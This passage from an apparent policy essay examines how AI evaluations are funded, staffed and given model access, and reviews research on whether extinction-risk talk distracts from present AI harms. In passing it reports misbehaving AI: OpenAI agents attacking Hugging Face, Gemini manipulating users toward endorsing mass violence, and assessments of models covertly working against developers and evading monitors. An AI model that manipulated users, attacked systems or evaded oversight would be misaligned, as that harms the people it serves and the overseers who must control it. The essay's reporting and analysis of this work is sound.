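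The new money pays for more than capability tests. METR's research used to focus on what AI agents can do, but METR now also studies whether they might take actions that no human intended, and whether anyone could detect and contain those actions. In 2026 its staff spent weeks looking for weaknesses in the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their agents, which is a form of safeguard evaluation. A donor attracted by METR's capability tests may have paid for other safety evaluations too. METR's summary of its fundraising lists these purposes without amounts, so it doesn't show how much money went to each kind of evaluation.

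### Foundations with different missions

The clearest case of a funder putting capability tests first is a 2025 call for proposals from Open Philanthropy, a large philanthropic funder now called Coefficient Giving. Open Philanthropy based its argument on "if-then commitments", in which a developer promises to take some step, such as pausing training, if a model reaches a certain level of capability. People who disagree about how fast AI will advance can all accept such a promise, because it has no effect until a model reaches that level. But the promise does little good if the capability test is unreliable.

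Open Philanthropy gave three reasons for thinking that the tests weren't good enough:

- Existing benchmarks were too easy, or too far removed from catastrophic risks, for a high score to show that a model was dangerous.
- Researchers didn't understand how capabilities grow, or how much better prompts and tools would raise a score.
- Outside evaluators already had trouble getting access to models, and tighter security would make this worse.

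Open Philanthropy expected most grants from its call for proposals on capability tests to last between six months and two years. For new benchmarks, it would consider only tests of agents, on capabilities such as cyber-offence, AI research and undermining human oversight, so a benchmark for racial bias in a chatbot would not have qualified. Researchers with safety proposals that didn't fit could apply to its separate calls for technical safety research and AI governance. The call for capability tests doesn't show how Open Philanthropy divides its total budget, so we can't tell from it whether those other calls lost money as a result.

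Part of the money was for things that could help other kinds of evaluation. Open Philanthropy offered to fund better access for outside testers and additions to Inspect, AISI's free testing software. Benchmarks from its earlier call, in 2023, had already saved other testers some work. The UK and US institutes used some of them to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. Several testers therefore benefited from the same spending, but all of them were testing capabilities.

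The clearest later awards went to Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI and runs the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. Epoch AI's *Support Us* lists about $34.6 million from Coefficient Giving between March 2025 and October 2026, including one grant of $22.7 million. Epoch doesn't attribute any of it to the 2025 call. Only one listed grant, $70,000 for FrontierMath, has a benchmark as its stated purpose. Another $2.7 million went to a tracker of data centres, so not all of the money was for capability tests.

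The Audacious Project, which gave RAND and METR their $38 million, differs from other funders in that it backs large charitable projects of every kind. According to RAND (2024), the other recipients that year included the Great Barrier Reef Foundation, the Global Methane Hub and Food4Education. If the fund had turned the AI project down, the money would probably have gone to another such cause, with very little going to people who test for bias. The fund therefore seems to have brought new money into AI evaluation. RAND and METR also planned to share their methods and tools with other researchers, which would make it cheaper for newer organisations to start testing.

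The $40 million that Vals AI raised also probably wouldn't have gone to a nonprofit, since its backers presumably expect a return. Vals is a for-profit company that tests how well models do the work of particular industries, and CNBC reports that it grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026. Its benchmarks are ordinary capability tests with no particular connection to danger, so the funding round is evidence of a market for evaluation but not much evidence about funding for safety.

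### What funders of work on present harms have bought

The Ford Foundation and the MacArthur Foundation are two of the main funders of groups that work on present harms. Their grants to three of these groups offer an early test of the distraction claim, because public alarm about human extinction rose sharply in the spring of 2023. If that alarm had quickly drawn money away from work on present harms, the 2023 grants should have been smaller than those of 2021.

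| Recipient | Grants in 2021 | Grants in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic Justice League | $0.57 million (Ford, five years) | $1.33 million (Ford, three years) and $0.50 million (MacArthur, two years) |
| AI for the People | $0.30 million (Ford) and $0.20 million (MacArthur, two years) | $0.35 million (MacArthur, two years) |
| Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) | $1.00 million (Ford, three years) and $1.00 million (MacArthur, two years) | $1.10 million (Ford, two years) |
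| Total | $3.07 million | $3.28 million |

The total rose by about 7 percent, which was less than US inflation over those two years. The Algorithmic Justice League received more than three times as much as before, while DAIR received about half as much. In November 2023, ten American foundations announced that they would give more than $200 million to efforts on present harms, but they set no timetable.

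So funding for these three groups did not collapse, which rules out the most dramatic version of the distraction claim but not crowding out. Without the alarm about extinction, Ford and MacArthur might have given more, or they might have given less, if the publicity made every AI-related cause look more urgent. We can't tell which from the list of grants. Grants also take months to arrange, and some of the 2023 ones may have been well under way before the alarm began.

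Later commitments were much larger. In October 2025 a coalition that includes the Ford, MacArthur and Packard foundations launched Humanity AI with a commitment of $500 million, an average of $100 million a year (MacArthur Foundation, *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*). Some of this goes through a pooled fund, and the members give the rest through their own programmes. It's hard to tell how much of the money is new, since a foundation could count grants it would have made anyway.

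Very little of the money is clearly for evaluation, which isn't one of the five priorities. Security comes closest, because the foundations want to hold companies to high standards on things like driverless cars and automated lending decisions, which would require someone to test those systems. The first grants from the pooled fund came to more than $18 million, including $10 million set aside for an open call. The Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026) names nine organisations that received $500,000 each. DAIR got its grant to connect community researchers, the Pulitzer Center to help journalists report on AI, and the AI Now Institute to work on accountability for AI's effects on labour, climate and government. Mellon doesn't describe any of the grants as paying for tests of models. But AI Now could well spend some of its money on measuring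 energy use, and Partnership on AI, another recipient, does research with companies and universities that might include testing.

These grants suggest a different explanation for any shortage of social-impact evaluation. Its natural supporters may have money but prefer to spend it on policy research, journalism and community organising. If so, cutting the budget for capability tests would not help people who measure bias, and they would do better to persuade Ford or MacArthur to fund measurement. This reading is tentative because the first round is less than 4 percent of the $500 million and the foundations' own grants may differ.

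The two sets of funders also overlap. The Packard Foundation belongs to Humanity AI and donates to METR. A Packard programme officer could in principle move money from one to the other, so the general rule that separate foundations compete very little doesn't apply to every grant.

Private donors have paid for some tests of behaviour and safeguards too. Founders Pledge, a charity that helps entrepreneurs give money away, backed two groups that test whether models manipulate people. One of them, FAR.AI, had found that Google's Gemini would manipulate users into endorsing mass violence, even though it refused the same request when asked directly. Google then built its own manipulation tests and cut the model's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points. Founders Pledge gave the money because the European Union's AI Office has to enforce the AI Act's rules on such risks but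 lacks the capacity. The demand for this testing came from a law and didn't depend on anyone first discovering a dangerous capability.

### Governments with one budget

CAISI is the clearest example of a fixed budget. It received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. With a flat budget, CAISI can do more testing of cyber capabilities only by spending less on its other work, unless the tests get cheaper.

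Congress may loosen that limit. A bill that the House science committee approved unanimously would give CAISI $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks the agency needs about $100 million. He proposed an amendment for that amount but withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know exactly what CAISI would need. The committee's senior Democrat said she would have supported the amendment.

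Obernolte later told a hearing that OpenAI's disclosure of the attack on Hugging Face showed how urgent CAISI's work was. The committee had approved the bill the month before the disclosure, and Obernolte had already suggested $100 million by then, so the attack can't explain either figure. It therefore isn't evidence that a failed capability test brought in money for everyone, though it may help the bill pass.

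AISI has far more to spend than CAISI. According to an opinion column in Mint, its annual budget is about £66 million, and it got £240 million from the British government in 2025, which would last between three and four years at that rate. The annual budget is well over six times CAISI's, so AISI can run large programmes on capabilities, behaviour and safeguards at the same time, where CAISI might have to pick one. But AISI's programmes still share one budget, and what ministers want tested affects how AISI divides it.

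Governments also fund outside evaluators. METR receives donations from AISI, and a small part of its income comes from a contract with the EU's AI Office to help assess the risk that people lose control of AI systems. Such contracts can add to an evaluator's income, but they can also draw it away from work it had planned, because a contract pays for a particular piece of work.

### Who should pay outside evaluators?

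The first table leaves out what developers spend on testing their own models, which may well be more than any amount in it. Developers also supply outside evaluators with things that would otherwise cost money. METR used free computing credits from OpenAI in its investigation of the Hugging Face attack but took no payment. According to METR's *Featured Research*, METR accepts access and credits from companies, but no compensation, for all its risk assessments of frontier models.

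METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, has acknowledged that refusing fees doesn't remove every conflict of interest, writing in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". METR depended on developers for free access to their models, and at the time it was willing to take donations from some of their employees, as long as these made up less than half of its funding. It has since stopped accepting donations from employees of frontier AI companies. Protos has reported an allegation, which it did not verify, that some of METR's money traces back to a large Anthropic shareholder who also funds journalism about AI risk.

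Relying on donations also limits how much an evaluator can do. Barnes wrote that fundraising was holding back METR's recruitment because AI companies offered such high salaries. More money has not fully solved the problem. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reported in September 2026 that METR was still struggling to hire enough researchers.

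Anthropic is paying Accenture for some of its outside testing. Staff from Faculty, Accenture's AI business, will work inside Anthropic to test safeguards and assess whether its models behave in line with human values. So at least one developer is spending money on safeguard and propensity evaluations, but it chose both the tests and the tester. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked in CNBC's report whether an auditor that published unfavourable findings would stop getting work.

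Anthropic says that money for independent evaluation should eventually come from "pooled or government sources". It is talking to METR and other nonprofits that plan to test parts of this arrangement with their own funds. Under a pooled system, each developer would pay into a common fund and someone else would choose the evaluators. This would raise money from developers on a scale that donations cannot match, without letting a developer reward a friendly tester or drop a critical one.

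Andrew Freedman, who runs the policy nonprofit Fathom, puts more weight on government oversight. He expects evaluators that depend on AI companies for revenue to "start rubber-stamping stuff" if nobody supervises them. Fathom proposes that governments license independent organisations to check whether companies meet set safety criteria. California's governor signed two bills along these lines in 2026, which Anthropic and OpenAI both supported, and Obernolte is a sponsor of a federal bill that includes the idea.

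A licence does not settle who pays. If developers hire the licensed organisations, an evaluator could still lose customers by being strict, though it could also lose its licence by being lax. The criteria would matter just as much to the different kinds of evaluation, because developers would have to get tested on whatever the criteria cover. A criterion on discrimination would create paid work for people who test for bias. If the criteria covered only catastrophic risks, the new money would go to tests of capabilities, behaviour and safeguards, and social-impact evaluation would still depend on foundations that have so far put most of their attention elsewhere.

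## Do they need the same people, access, computing power and tools?

Money can't buy everything an evaluator needs, because only so many people can do the work and developers decide how long outsiders may spend with an unreleased model. Economists call a resource rival if one person's use of it leaves less for everyone else, as with a skilled tester's time, and non-rival if any number of people can use it at once, as with free software. Different kinds of evaluation can compete for rival resources even when each has its own funder, but they can all use the same non-rival ones if these suit the work.

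### Staff, time, computing power and secrets

Many of the best-known outside evaluators are small. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC, and two of them worked on the investigation into why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. At least 4 percent of METR's workforce was therefore studying behaviour when it could have been testing capabilities. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the team still had more material than it could get through without help from AI agents.

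Time with a model is scarce too. In July 2026, some testers told Axios that they were getting far less of it before release, in some cases days instead of weeks (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*). Testers also often have to share a single connection to the model, with a cap on usage.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the shared connection handles 100,000 requests a day. One evaluator needs 300,000 requests for a capability test, and another needs 250,000 for a bias test. If the developer gives them five days, they have 500,000 requests, which is 50,000 too few, so at least one has to cut its test. If it gives them three weeks, they have 2.1 million, which is enough for both tests. Both evaluators would do better to ask the developer for more time than to compete for requests within the five days.

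Computing power is harder to share out, because tests keep getting bigger. Testers told Axios that the cost of computing was making it prohibitively expensive to build benchmarks that measure security skills accurately. Propensity tests can need a lot of computing as well, because they often look for behaviour that is rare. If a model misbehaves in a fraction r of runs, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent runs is:

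1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

The table shows how many runs a tester needs for a 95 percent chance of catching the behaviour, and what those runs would cost at a hypothetical $20 each.

| How often the model misbehaves | Runs needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of runs | 29 | $580 |
| 1% of runs | 299 | $5,980 |
| 0.1% of runs | 2,995 | $59,900 |

Testing for a behavior that is ten times rarer takes about ten times as much computing power. A propensity tester who wants to rule out a one-in-a-thousand disaster could therefore use up computing power that a capability tester wanted. Social-impact evaluators are less likely to compete for it, because many bias tests consist of short questions, which take far less computing power to run than a long task for an agent.

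Some test material is also scarce. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that clients had asked for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, in which models would have to find and exploit serious unpublished software flaws, known as zero-days. He said that to build it responsibly, his team would have to buy information about such flaws on the exploit market. One can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and the Russian and North Korean governments bid up the price. Twenty would cost $1 million to $2 million, or 10 to 20 percent of CAISI's annual budget.

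An evaluator could use the same zero-day vulnerability to test several models for as long as it stayed secret and unpatched. It might also be useful in a propensity test of whether an agent exploits a flaw without being asked to. But it wouldn't help test whether a model gives women worse medical advice, so spending money on it would leave less for bias testers only if they shared a budget with the evaluator.

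One AI company told Canal not to worry, because its model could look for new flaws on the open internet. That would avoid the purchase price, but the model would be searching other people's live systems for flaws, which seems little better.

Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said the short testing windows, limited access and expensive benchmarks were largely because developers let testers in voluntarily. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side," he told Axios. Different kinds of evaluation may therefore also compete for developers' goodwill. An evaluator that has just persuaded a developer to allow an awkward test of its safeguards may hesitate to ask what the company pays its content moderators.

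### What evaluators can share

Inspect, AISI's open-source testing software, is the best example of a tool that many kinds of evaluation can use. A test in Inspect has three main parts. The dataset is a list of inputs, usually with the correct answer or some other target for each. The solver determines what happens to each input. It might just ask the model a question, or it might run the model for hours as an agent with tools. The scorer compares the result with the target, either by checking for an exact match or by having another model grade it.

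For a hacking test, the dataset could be practice computers, each with a secret string hidden on it. The solver gives the model a command line inside a sandbox, and the scorer checks whether the model found the string. For a bias test, the dataset could be questions about two people from different groups, written so that the right answer is that nobody can tell. The solver sends the model the questions, and the scorer counts how often the model picks the answer that fits a stereotype. Inspect's public catalogue includes both kinds of test, among them BBQ, a set of questions about social bias.

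The bias tester can reuse the hacking test's code for connecting to each company's models, running thousands of questions at once and recording every answer. The tester still needs a new dataset and scorer, which require someone who knows which stereotypes to look for and how people express them. The tester has no use for the sandbox, which may well have been the hardest part of the hacking test to build.

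Capability and propensity testers can share only some of the methods for drawing out a model's full ability. Better agent tools help propensity testers too, since an agent that keeps failing by accident never gets far enough to misbehave. But a capability tester may also fine-tune the model for a dangerous task or use a version without safety training, and either could change how the model tends to behave. Propensity results from that version could be wrong for the one customers will use. The two testers would then need separate runs, and perhaps separate models.

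Statistical methods carry over to almost any kind of test. Suppose a model gets medical questions wrong 10 percent of the time for one group of patients and 14 percent for another. With 100 questions per group, the standard error of that difference (its typical size from chance alone) is about 4.6 percentage points, so the 4-point gap could easily be due to chance. With 2,500 questions per group, the standard error is about 0.9 points, and chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large. A hacking test that compares two models needs the same calculation, so if capability testers publish software for it, bias testers can use it right away.

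Both kinds of evaluation can also use the same terms for outside evaluators. The AI Evaluator Forum has published a standard, AEF-1, that evaluators can use to document the conditions they worked under. More than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter in September 2026 asking for minimum conditions of independence. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that the conditions include barring evaluators from being owned by frontier AI companies, doing other significant business with them, or receiving payment that depends on the findings. Nothing in those conditions is specific to catastrophic risk, so developers who accepted them for cyber tests would find it hard to explain why they shouldn't apply to an audit for discrimination.

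Legal protection for researchers could be the most widely useful of these. Researchers testing for racist output and those testing for weapons instructions may both have to provoke a model into breaking its developer's rules, which could get their accounts suspended. A promise from the developer not to ban or sue people who test in good faith would protect both groups, and extending it to one more researcher would cost very little. A promise limited to catastrophic risks would not protect those testing for racist output.

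### Evaluators inside the companies

The biggest change in access began in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in his company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same, with what he called "employee-like access". Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that embedded evaluators can observe a model during training, follow the decisions about how to build and release it, and speak directly to employees.

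Anthropic chose Accenture as its first partner, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of work. Their combined investment would average at least $400 million a year. That money could pay for training many new evaluators, but it could also be used to hire away those who already work at small nonprofits. It is too early to know which will happen, though it matters a great deal to everyone else who needs the same people.

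OpenAI named its first four assessors on 16 November. Their subjects are alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms vary a lot between assessors.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice | Four months; OpenAI approves the employees it can speak to |
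| METR | Alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | A narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests work | Six weeks; no published results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | Models during training, to find unwanted behaviour and improve alignment | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings published |

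All of this is propensity or safeguard work. This is good news for people who worry about catastrophe but think capability tests get too much of the available effort, because the deepest access OpenAI has offered is going to the tests they wanted. This first phase has no place for people who want to measure bias, privacy, environmental impact or working conditions.

Privacy and bias testers could also use the access OpenAI is giving to outside assessors. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI will provide source code, training data, monitoring systems and the like, depending on what each evaluation needs. A privacy tester could find personal records in the training data and then check whether the model repeats them. A bias tester could use the monitoring systems to check whether OpenAI flags some groups of users unfairly. Transluce already works on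 child safety as well as rogue agents, so at least one of the four firms has interests beyond catastrophic risk.

The agreed scope excludes these tests, and the companies have mostly described that scope in terms of severe risks. The Decoder reports that in June 2026 Amodei called for mandatory outside testing in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up those dangers. Anthropic says that Accenture will draw on its knowledge of how businesses use AI, which could lead Accenture's staff to look at everyday failures too, but that would be a side benefit that nobody has promised.

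Whether social-impact evaluators could join later depends partly on how broad the access is. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Its staff can use a handful of models, read the models' raw reasoning and review selected tests. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether they get it. OpenAI must also approve the people Transluce sends, and it can ask for redactions before publication, although an unredacted report will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. OpenAI pays for computing but not for Transluce's work.

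Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reports OpenAI's reply that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of partners and pointed out that nobody had forced OpenAI to do this, but concluded that it had not met Altman's pledge.

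Talking to employees may be difficult even where the contract allows it. In October, OpenAI fired three people, saying they had violated its policies on sensitive information. Two of them said publicly that they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

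Narrow access makes different kinds of evaluation compete with each other. If every new subject needs its own negotiation, approved staff and list of permitted documents, a privacy test and an alignment test both draw on the developer's limited willingness to cooperate. An evaluator with nearly the same access as an employee could investigate a privacy problem in their spare time, without another negotiation. So social-impact evaluators have a stake in the argument over Altman's pledge, even though the people arguing about it are mostly worried about catastrophe. But broad access would not help them much if everyone who had it lacked the time or expertise to investigate social impacts.

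### Are the researchers the same people?

Capability evaluations and other safety evaluations often need the same people when they test for catastrophic risks. METR, Apollo Research and AISI all study how models behave as well as what they can do, and an engineer who can run agents in a sandbox is useful for both. This overlap makes it easy for the two kinds of evaluation to share methods, but it also means they compete directly for staff.

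The evidence on people who work on present harms comes from studies of academic publishing. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and kept 6,442 about AI safety or AI ethics. They define ethics as work on matters such as fairness, accountability and present harms, and safety as work on catastrophic risk and technical problems such as robustness. Using keywords, they classified 2,874 papers as purely safety, 2,959 as purely ethics and 609 as mixed. The two fields are almost the same size at these conferences, but the six-year totals do not show whether one has been growing at the other's expense.

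Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1 percent of co-authorship ties among safety and ethics specialists were between members of the same group. If the specialists had chosen co-authors from the two groups at random, the figure would have been about 51 percent.

The divide between safety and ethics specialists is also easy to exaggerate. The paper reports that 73.5 percent of safety specialists' ties were with other safety specialists, and 68.2 percent of ethics specialists' ties were with other ethics specialists. The overall figure is higher than both because it counts each tie between the camps once, while the same tie counts in both camps' percentages. For every 100 ties between the camps, those percentages imply about 277 ties within safety and 214 within ethics, so 491 of 591 ties, or 83.1 percent, stay within a camp. The numbers match only if the calculation leaves out everyone who publishes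 on both subjects.

Of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 51 percent count as mixed. The headline figure therefore seems to describe how specialists behave, and they are only about half of the researchers in the network. But the keywords make it easy to count as mixed. "AI transparency" is on the safety list and "transparency" is on the ethics list, so a single phrase could put a paper in both. The share of people who work seriously on both subjects is probably well below half.

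The paper's best-known claim, from its abstract, is that 5 percent of papers account for more than 85 percent of the links between the fields, but the results are about authors, not papers. The best-connected 5 percent of authors lie on 88.1 percent of the shortest co-author chains between a safety specialist and an ethics specialist. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4 percent. A few prolific people connect almost everybody in this network, so the concentration is mostly not a sign of a split between safety and ethics.

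Co-authorship distances support the same conclusion. A chain of five or fewer co-authorship links connects 16.9 percent of pairs made up of one safety specialist and one ethics specialist, compared with 23.6 percent of pairs of safety specialists and 15.0 percent of pairs of ethics specialists. By this measure, ethics specialists are slightly closer to safety specialists than to each other, despite the supposed lack of contact between the two groups.

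For *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) collected 1,775 AI ethics papers from the field's two main conferences and 1,780 AI safety papers from journals, conferences, laboratories and individual researchers. They used a language model, GPT-6 Luna, to score how much each paper engaged with the other field and how much it combined the two fields' concerns. The model classified 95.4 percent of the papers under a category called disengagement.

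That is less bad than it sounds, because a paper lands in this category if it scores low on both scales, and a paper on measuring the electricity used in training has no particular reason to discuss rogue agents. The scores are also somewhat uncertain. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked 272 papers themselves, and agreement was initially 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for combining concerns, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed their own scores where they found them convincing, so the later figures aren't fully independent of the model.

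By Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's count, about 75 percent of the ethics papers never refer to the safety field, and about 60 percent of the safety papers never refer to the ethics field. Yet researchers in both fields work on some of the same testing problems, such as inflated benchmarks, test questions that leak into training data, and metrics that don't measure what they should. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that keeping the fields apart can lead researchers in one to rediscover what those in the other already know.

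Neither study counts evaluators separately, and much of the relevant work never appears at a conference. But if evaluators are separated in much the same way as specialists, they would compete less for staff, because METR is unlikely to want someone trained to interview content moderators for a hacking test. Rapid hiring at AISI would then do little direct harm to a group that studies labour conditions. However, the same separation would also slow the spread of tools. Although Inspect is free to everyone, a bias researcher who has never heard of it may spend months building something similar.

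The two kinds of evaluation could still compete for staff over a longer period, as students choose what to specialise in. A computer science student could learn to measure bias or to test agents, and if one career pays much better, many students will choose it. Co-authorship figures for 2020 to 2025 wouldn't show those choices. Measuring them would require data on where new graduates go and what they would otherwise have done.

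The few papers that combine the fields do little to spread test methods. Of the 59 that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh put in this group, about a third address moral reasoning and none address how well systems withstand attack, compared with about 20 percent of the disengaged papers. Roytburg and Miller propose a more practical joint project, a benchmark that requires a model both to resist attempts to get around its safeguards and to treat groups of people fairly. A safeguard tester with access to a model and a working Inspect setup could add harmless requests written in several dialects, then count how often the model wrongly refuses each one. This would take little extra computing. The tester would mostly need help from someone who knows the dialects, and people with that knowledge are more likely to attend ethics conferences than to work at METR.

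## Does concern about catastrophic risk take attention from present harms?

The claim that alarm about catastrophe distracts from present harms spread in 2023. That March, an open letter called for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and in May the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Big bang, low bar* recounts that the editors of *Nature* then urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday".

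*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a July 2023 essay in Noema by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, describes how concern about extinction could distract from present harms. Governments pass only so many laws a year, academics have limited time, and funders pay for whatever society treats as a priority. People also have limited attention and take cues from each other about where to direct it, so public debate tends to settle on a few subjects. Extinction is frightening enough to become one of them, and it can push out others even if nobody wants that.

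They add that rules written with a rogue superintelligence in mind may be bad for other purposes. A limit on publishing AI models openly might help prevent such a system from emerging, but it could also hinder efforts to make AI more transparent or to prevent monopolies.

Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, complained more specifically that October that treating hypothetical existential harms as more important than existing ones shifts "the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention". Roytburg and Miller call the feared result "deferred justice", in which fairness must wait until the speculative risks have been dealt with. Most of the evidence is about what ordinary people worry about, rather than the budgets and laws that concern Buolamwini.

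*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) cites the philosopher David Thorstad, who argues that technology companies talk about existential risk to look responsible and reduce the pressure on them over present harms. Some companies could have this motive even if the tactic fails, so evidence about the public's worries can't show whether they do.

Richards and colleagues object to making extinction risk a global priority, partly because they think extinction by a rogue AI is extremely unlikely. They don't want research on existential risk to stop, though. They think some of it already helps, such as work on detecting manipulative behaviour, and they accept that talk of rogue AI gets policymakers interested in safety.

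### Do people have a fixed amount of worry?

The psychologist Elke Weber proposed that people have a "finite pool of worry". If the pool is fixed, someone who becomes more worried about one threat becomes less worried about others, so reading about extinction should make people less concerned about biased algorithms. The opposing hypothesis, affect generalisation, predicts that worry about one threat raises concern about others. *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* describes the evidence on the two hypotheses as mixed.

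Researchers have mostly tested the hypothesis on concern about climate change, which fell after the 2008 recession, as the hypothesis predicts. The COVID-19 pandemic was a much harder test because it gave almost everyone a large new worry within a few weeks.

One result from the pandemic supports Weber. Oleg Smirnov, a political scientist at Stony Brook University, studied climate discussion on Twitter from 2019 to 2021 (TBR News Media, *COVID woes reduced the level of climate change concerns, SBU study says*). As COVID cases and deaths rose, tweets about the climate became less negative and expressed less fear and anger, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The finite pool of worry* (2022).

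Surveys, however, found little change in how serious people thought climate change was. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19*, questioned the same 1,858 British people in April 2019 and again in June 2020, when the country was still under fairly strict lockdown. People thought climate change was just as serious as before on three of four measures. The fourth, how serious it was for "you and your family", fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. But on Twitter, the share of British tweets that included the word "climate" fell by more than half, from 0.145 to 0.064 percent.

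People chose to talk about the climate much less during the pandemic, though they remained almost exactly as concerned about it. The volume of covid tweets alone does not explain the drop. Tweets containing "covid" made up about 1.5 percent of the total, so if they had displaced every other subject equally, the climate share would have fallen only to about 0.143 percent.

*Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023) found the same split in the United States, Italy and China. As people became more worried about COVID and paid more attention to it, their attention to climate change fell but their worry about it did not. The paper, which Weber co-authored, concluded that there may be a finite pool of attention but that evidence for a finite pool of worry is limited. *Climate change worry in the times of the COVID-19 pandemic* (Stefkovics, Ágoston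 and colleagues, 2024) even found that fear of COVID reinforced climate concern across 28 European countries.

The pandemic results weaken the idea that alarm about extinction makes people care less about discrimination, but they fit what Richards and colleagues wrote about attention. The comparison with AI is loose because a virus and a warming climate are separate problems. Rogue AI and biased AI come from the same technology, so news about one might remind people of the other.

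### The experiment with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the distraction claim in three online survey experiments with 10,800 people in total. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to select favorable results afterwards. The first study had 3,000 American participants in February 2024, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and the third had 4,800 Americans that June.

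One group of participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as an existential threat. A second group read about AI's immediate risks, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that what the groups read would differ in subject but not in tone.

Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits in up to three ways. "Capability" was how likely they thought AI was to cause an outcome or be capable of causing it, "likelihood" was how likely they thought the outcome was within ten years, and "impact" was how significant they thought it would be if it happened. As intended, the headlines about existential risk raised AI's perceived capability to cause such risks, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in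 the third.

The table shows how the same headlines affected people's ratings of immediate risks, compared with the control group. A negative number would support the distraction claim.

| Rating of immediate risks | Study | Scale | Effect in points | Approximate 95% interval | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.00 |
| Capability | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.0 to 0.2 | 0.22 |
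| Capability | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | −0.1 to 0.4 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.0 to 0.7 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | −0.2 to 0.3 | 0.71 |
| Impact | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | −0.7 to −0.1 | 0.051 |
| Impact | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | −0.2 to 0.4 | 0.67 |

The effects and adjusted P-values are from the paper. A P-value is the probability of a result at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and the adjusted version accounts for the 69 hypotheses tested across the three studies. The intervals are rough because they are calculated from the unadjusted P-values. For impact in the third study, for example, the unadjusted P-value is 0.45, which corresponds to an effect of about 0.76 standard errors. The standard error is therefore about 0.11 / 0.76 = 0.15, and the interval runs roughly two standard errors either side of 0.11.

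Six of the seven effects are positive, although only the one from the first study is clearly different from zero after the adjustment. The seventh is a fall of 0.42 points in perceived impact, which narrowly misses statistical significance at the usual 0.05 level. A supporter of the distraction claim could reasonably cite it. But the third study, which was larger, found a small rise, and its interval makes a fall of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale unlikely.

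The gap between those two results is bigger than chance would usually produce. Differences between the studies might help explain it. Half the people in the second study were British, and each person in it rated only one statement for each kind of outcome, while people in the third study rated all of them. Hoes and Gilardi call the evidence on impact mixed and say they found no consistent sign of distraction, which is a fair reading.

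In the third study, people rated immediate risks above existential ones for both capability and likelihood. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is strange if they took human extinction literally. This may be only because the scale ended at 10, which left no room to rate one very bad outcome far above another.

The experiment has several limits as a test of what Richards and colleagues described:

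- Participants read five headlines once, while the public had months of coverage in 2023.
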